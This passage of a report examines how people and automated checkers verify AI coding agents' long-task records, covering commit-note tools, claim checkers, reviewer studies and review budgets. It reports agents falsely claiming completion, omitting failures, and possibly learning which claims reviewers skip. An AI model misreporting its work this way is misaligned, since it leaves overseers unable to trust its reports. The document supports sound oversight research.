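Agent Note, a similar tool, uses Git's built-in notes, which attach extra text to a commit without changing it. In the sample record in Agent Note's *How It Works*, software fills in the model, the time, the tools used and the files the agent touched, and the record also includes the user's request and the agent's reply verbatim. The tool can also add a summary to a pull request for AI reviewers. It instructs them to treat the summary as a guide to the author's intent, "not as proof that the implementation is correct", which is sensible because an agent's explanation can still be false after it is saved.

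The link between a commit and its session can break. According to Entire, hooks sometimes fail to fire, and squash merging on GitLab, a common method that combines several commits into one, drops the identifier by default. If the tool can't upload a transcript, it gives a warning but still lets the code through. With *git-memento*, another tool based on notes, the notes can get lost when someone rewrites the history, and GitHub doesn't display them by default.

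Transcripts also contain things nobody meant to publish. Khan and K S found text resembling passwords or access keys in 16 of their 45 sessions. Entire removes the secrets it detects but describes this as best-effort, and anyone can read the transcripts of a public project. Developers also may not want colleagues to read every exchange they have with an agent. In its assessment *Entire CLI* (2026), the software consultancy Thoughtworks suggests trying the tool in teams with a strong culture of trust.

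### Where checking fails

The most basic failure is a missing log. Of Yang and colleagues' 395 disputed claims, 56 remained unresolved because the records were inconclusive, and long tasks make gaps in the records more likely. In Khan and K S's data, 19 of the 45 sessions spanned more than a day, and a tool that reloaded only the first two megabytes of each transcript would miss 48% of the recorded text. The evidence may also be in a different session. When one session read a file that another had written, the typical gap was almost nine days. Even a complete log is good evidence only if it is intact. Signatures can help to confirm this, as GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) explains for commits.

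Claims about reasons are even harder to check. A checker can flag a stated cause for a crash if the agent never isolated that cause, but it can't tell from the log why an agent preferred one library to another. Finding that out requires experiments on the agent.

A claim check also starts from the sentences in the report, so it would pass the log entry that left out the shop's 60 rejected addresses. To find an omission, the checker has to start from the log or the request. With Basu's receipts, a checker can list every tool call the agent didn't mention, but most of those calls don't matter to the reader. A list of failed calls would be much shorter, since 193 of 20,577 calls failed in Khan and K S's sessions, or about four per session. But skipped work leaves no failed call, so the checker also needs a list of what the agent was supposed to do, like the file lists in OverclaimBench.

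A checker may make the same mistake as the agent or another checker. FaithDetector misses 13% of unfaithful claims. Two such checkers with independent errors would both miss fewer than 2%, but if they missed the same claims, the second would catch nothing more. In one *VeriCUA* case, every judge approved a finished video, although the text was at the top of the picture instead of the centre. The tool detected the error because it examined a preview frame. A second checker is therefore more useful if it examines different evidence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their human labels may share errors with FaithDetector, which would make its scores too high.

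Finally, checking more of the evidence takes more tokens. Xu and colleagues' judges used about 1,200 tokens per run when they saw only the final answer, and 5,000 to 5,500 when they saw the whole trajectory. On these short runs, the last 30% of the trajectory was about as useful as all of it, but that may not hold on longer ones. In another *VeriCUA* case, an agent had to choose the nearest park, and two of three judges missed a map showing that its choice was wrong, which had appeared 18 steps before the end.

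If a long task produced a log of two million tokens and a report with 40 claims, reading the whole log separately for each claim would take 80 million tokens. Searching the log would take far fewer, but a search for "48 passed" will find the successful test run and may miss the later edit that made its result out of date.

A checker who can't verify every claim can start with claims that something is finished. In *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported reports on building or improving agents were claims of completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense because inventing a failure would rarely help an agent get its work accepted.

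## Can people review long tasks from these records?

Even a good automatic checker misses some false claims and leaves others unresolved, so a person usually decides whether to merge or deploy the work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they make this decision. Most of the developers had at least seven years' experience, and 12 used agents every day.

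### What developers read and what they skip

These developers began overseeing the agent before it did any work. They listed things it must never delete, maintained a file of standing instructions, agreed on a plan with it, and split the work into pieces small enough to test. They rarely watched it run. Most never chose to look at its reasoning, and those who did only skimmed it. Their usual sign of trouble was an unusually long run or conversation.

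Most of the discussion was about review after the agent had finished. The developers had four shortcuts for this, and earlier cases show how each can fail.

| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Treat the agreed plan as an account of the work | The agent departs from the plan without saying so |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is right | All 225 tests passed, but the agent had pushed its work to the wrong branch |
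| Skim the summary, the stated reasons or the function names | A report said all changes were in place, though some controls still lacked the new menu |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar technology | An agent confidently misstated how a tool behaves |

One developer would read the agent's closing summary and conclude that it had done the right thing "based on what it said". This check compares one part of the record with another, so it can't expose an error that appears in both. Another developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". A third gave two agents the same task and felt safer when the results agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

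Developers lost track mainly because they hadn't written the code. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Corrections made this worse, since an agent that fixes one thing may change others, and the developer has to review everything again.

Some were much stricter about important code. One approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system, because colleagues relied on that person to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent run unchecked on a prototype.

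Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The participants mostly gave agents small tasks, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this is why participants could manage without watching the agents work. On a task that runs all day, the same shortcuts would have to cover much more work.

### More finished work, less understanding

In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers move from an assistant to an agent. Twenty students who regularly used GitHub Copilot spent 40 minutes with it and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that can edit files and run code by itself. The students analysed data from the web, added features or fixed bugs.

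Participants solved 25% of the tasks with Copilot and 60% with the agent. A correct solution took 25.1 minutes of their own time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent, or about 28 minutes including the agent's working time.

But just over half of the participants (55%) said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, although with so few participants this could be chance (p = 0.07). With Copilot, they ran the code themselves, and one said its errors helped them understand the changes. With the agent, they tended to ask it to run the code and explain what it had done. One had to ask whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. Even on tasks of less than an hour, participants were starting to rely mainly on the agent's account to follow the work.

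The students were new to agents, and both tools used models from early 2025, so the gap in success rates is out of date. The shift from running code to asking about it probably still holds.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month.

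| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without writing anything.

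The percentages understate how much unreviewed work this added. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. People commented on about 65 of these, up from 39, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Pull requests reviewed with comments didn't get merged faster either. The slowest tenth had taken at least 63 hours from first commit to merge, and in 2026 they took at least 73. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by letting work skip human review. Late in the period, it began to approve some pull requests automatically.

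This was one company with unlimited AI budgets, but open-source projects show a similar trend. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. The comment rate was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of automated agents.

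### What a steady reversal rate can hide

When merged code turns out to be bad, developers can reverse it with another pull request that undoes the change. The share of such reversals at the company fell slightly as human review thinned. It would be easy to conclude that review was as thorough as ever, but the reversal rate depends on more than review:

reversal rate = q(1 − c)v

Here q is the share of proposed changes with a serious fault, c is the share of those faults that review catches, and v is the share of the remaining faults that somebody later notices and undoes. This simple version assumes that every change review doesn't stop is merged. The numbers below are invented.

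| | Faulty changes (q) | Caught in review (c) | Noticed later and undone (v) | Faults that reach the product | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough review | 10% | 60% | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| Thin review | 10% | 20% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

Twice as many faults reach the product under thin review, but the reversal rate is the same. The value of v could easily fall along with c, because people who no longer read the code are less likely to recognise a fault in it. They may also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one.

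The company's data gives some reason to suspect the latter. At the usage levels of April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests and 1.4-fold for reversals. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. A separate test provided evidence against a surge in rework. After an AI-written pull request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature.

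More reassuringly, the rate may also have held steady because AI reviewers caught what people missed, or because the agents' code contained fewer faults. The data is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it can't show that human review stayed thorough, and the falling share of reviews with comments suggests that it didn't.

### Judging finished work from a summary

Controlled studies can measure review more directly, because the experimenters know which results are wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. An agent browsed the web to answer questions such as how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium.

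In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary display, which lists each step and adds summaries. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order and believed a log entry saying that the agent had put three items in the cart, when the cart contained only two. In the aquarium task, the agent often couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only half of the affected participants noticed the estimate.

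The second study compared three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is tentative.

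The third study added the checklist, with links to the evidence, to the ordinary display. Each participant judged four answers with the checklist and four without it. Participants were right in 37 of 48 judgments with the checklist and 35 of 48 without it. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it.

This may be because the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account. If the agent falsely reported meeting a requirement, the participant saw a green tick beside it, and this neater presentation can make a false claim more convincing.

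Two other studies found clearer benefits. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested an interface for following long agent runs. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the same searches and filters.

| Study | People and task | Comparison | Accuracy and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | 12 people judged whether answers were right | Flowchart, linked text, checklist | 57%, 63% and 77% of all judgments right; 6.5, 6.5 and 8.7 minutes each |
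| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 people judged whether answers were right | Ordinary display with and without a linked checklist | 77% right in 221 seconds with it; 73% in 233 seconds without |
| *AgentGUI* | 8 people answered questions about what an agent had done | New interface and a dashboard | 93% right with the interface, 80% with the dashboard; faster with the interface |
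| Zhang and colleagues | 14 people verified a web agent's answers | Reopened evidence pages and a standard interface | Less time and effort with the evidence pages, on tasks completed correctly |

*AgentGUI* asked people to find facts in a run, such as how the agent had spent its time. This is easier than noticing that a plausible conclusion is wrong, which may be why accuracy improved more. All four comparisons are small. They test better presentations against plainer ones, so they don't show how well people would judge without an AI-written account.

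None of these studies tests how well people can judge days of agent work from its records. The longest runs are in *Atlas* (2026), where 14 participants reviewed research runs that lasted 84 minutes on average and each left about 170 files and other items.

### One hour of review

A rough budget shows why length matters so much. Suppose that an agent writes one page of record for each hour it works, and that each page contains five claims a person could check. The reviewer has an hour, reads a page in two minutes, and needs four minutes to check a claim. That is about how long participants in the third study took to judge one answer. With P pages and N claims, the share the reviewer can check is

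share = (60 − 2P) / 4N

up to a maximum of 100%.

| Agent's work | Pages | Claims | Reading time | Claims checked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2 | 10 | 4 minutes | 10 | 100% |
| 8 hours | 8 | 40 | 16 minutes | 11 | 28% |
| 16 hours | 16 | 80 | 32 minutes | 7 | 9% |
| 24 hours | 24 | 120 | 48 minutes | 3 | 3% |

The share a reviewer can check falls faster than the record grows because a longer record takes more time to read, which leaves less time for checking. The record of a 30-hour task would take the whole hour just to read.

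Better tools would speed up each check. If a check took two minutes, the reviewer could cover 55% of the claims in the eight-hour record, but still only 5% in the 24-hour one. Zhang and colleagues examined 96 web-agent runs and found that only 297 of 1,177 steps mattered for verifying the answers, so a tool that finds the right steps could save a lot of searching. Their tool found 86% of the relevant pages, but those runs averaged only 12 steps, and it might do worse on a run of thousands of steps.

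The agent could also write less. If it described 24 hours of work in eight pages with 40 claims, the reviewer could again check 28% of them. But the agent would then decide what to leave out, and the reviewer would see a smaller share of the work.

Even an hour of review per pull request is a generous assumption. At the company that doubled its output, reviewing a developer's 44 monthly pull requests at that rate would take colleagues 44 hours, more than a full working week.

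### Random checks and decisive claims

A reviewer who can check only 11 of 40 claims can pick them at random, which gives every false claim the same 28% chance of discovery, even those the reviewer would not have suspected. If three of the 40 claims are false, the chance of finding at least one is 63%. If eight are false, about the rate in FaithDetector's test, the chance is 94%. Since false claims tend to come in groups, finding one is a good reason to send the whole report back.

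The other option is to start with the claims that the decision to merge or deploy depends on. For a change to a customer database, these might include whether every record arrived, whether the tests ran on the final version, and whether the backup can be restored. If there are six such claims, checking them takes 24 minutes, which leaves time for five random checks among the other 34.

| Plan | Chance of finding one false claim that decides the merge | Chance of finding one false claim elsewhere |
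|---|---|---|
| 11 random checks | 28% | 28% |
| 6 decisive claims, then 5 random checks | 100% | 15% |

The table assumes that a check never goes wrong. If that is true, the second plan is better for a single decision, because a false claim about a backup could be disastrous, while one about a menu colour does little harm.

Its weakness is that the reviewer has to know which claims are decisive, and the most important one may be missing from the report. In the shop's case, the report didn't mention the 60 addresses that hadn't been copied. Reviewers can guard against this by using the original request to write their questions before they open the report.

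Random checks are more useful for judging an agent over many tasks. A company that checks a few random claims in every report will soon have a fair estimate of how often the agent's claims are false. Checking only the claims that reviewers find suspicious wouldn't provide this estimate. If agents learned from reviewers' decisions, random checks would also make it harder for them to learn which claims reviewers don't check.

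Bodkin and colleagues propose spot checks on the reviewers too. An independent auditor would pick a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. Auditing only a sample takes less work, and the prospect of an audit might encourage people to read more of what they approve. The audits are still only a proposal, but Bodkin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked more.

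### Do AI reviewers relieve the shortage?

The strongest evidence that AI reviewers help comes from CRBugBench, a benchmark built from real bugs that developers later confirmed. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used it to test AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each containing one such bug. The best reviewer, running on Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. Each review cost about $3 and took ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, scored 47.7%, so current models may well do better than either.

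AI reviewers also find bugs that people miss. The researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that the original human review had caught and missed, so the sample doesn't show what share people normally catch. Opus 5 caught 64% of the missed bugs, which brings the combined total for people and Opus 5 to 82%. People were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while the AI reviewers were better at catching severe bugs.

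Relying on AI reviewers is risky because a false handoff record can mislead them as well as people. In one task, the pull request description and a code comment both described the intended behaviour, which the code didn't implement, and every model approved the faulty line. The AI reviewers spent about 75% of their steps reading and searching and only 8% running code. Their results were up to 25.5% worse on a large company's private code, where bugs more often depended on knowledge of the project.

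AI reviews also add to what people have to read. Opus 5's reviews averaged more than 1,000 words, with about six findings each. At two minutes per 500-word page, someone with 15 pull requests would need an hour to read the AI reviews alone. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find a larger number of minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time.

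How much work an AI reviewer saves a person depends on what it reports. If it identifies a faulty line and supplies a test that fails there, the person can confirm the bug in a minute without searching for it. If it reports no serious problems, the person has to trust that verdict or repeat the review, just as with the original agent's report. Suppose that 10 in every 100 changes contain a serious bug and the AI reviewer catches 72% of them. After the developers fix those, about three bugs remain in changes that appear to have been approved twice.

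Skipping human review may be acceptable for small changes with little at stake, the only case in which Yang and colleagues would allow it. They want a person to make the final decision on anything more consequential. Some AI researchers have already gone beyond that limit. Bodkin and colleagues quote one at OpenAI who sees no real choice but to have a second copy of GPT-6 Astra read what the first one wrote.
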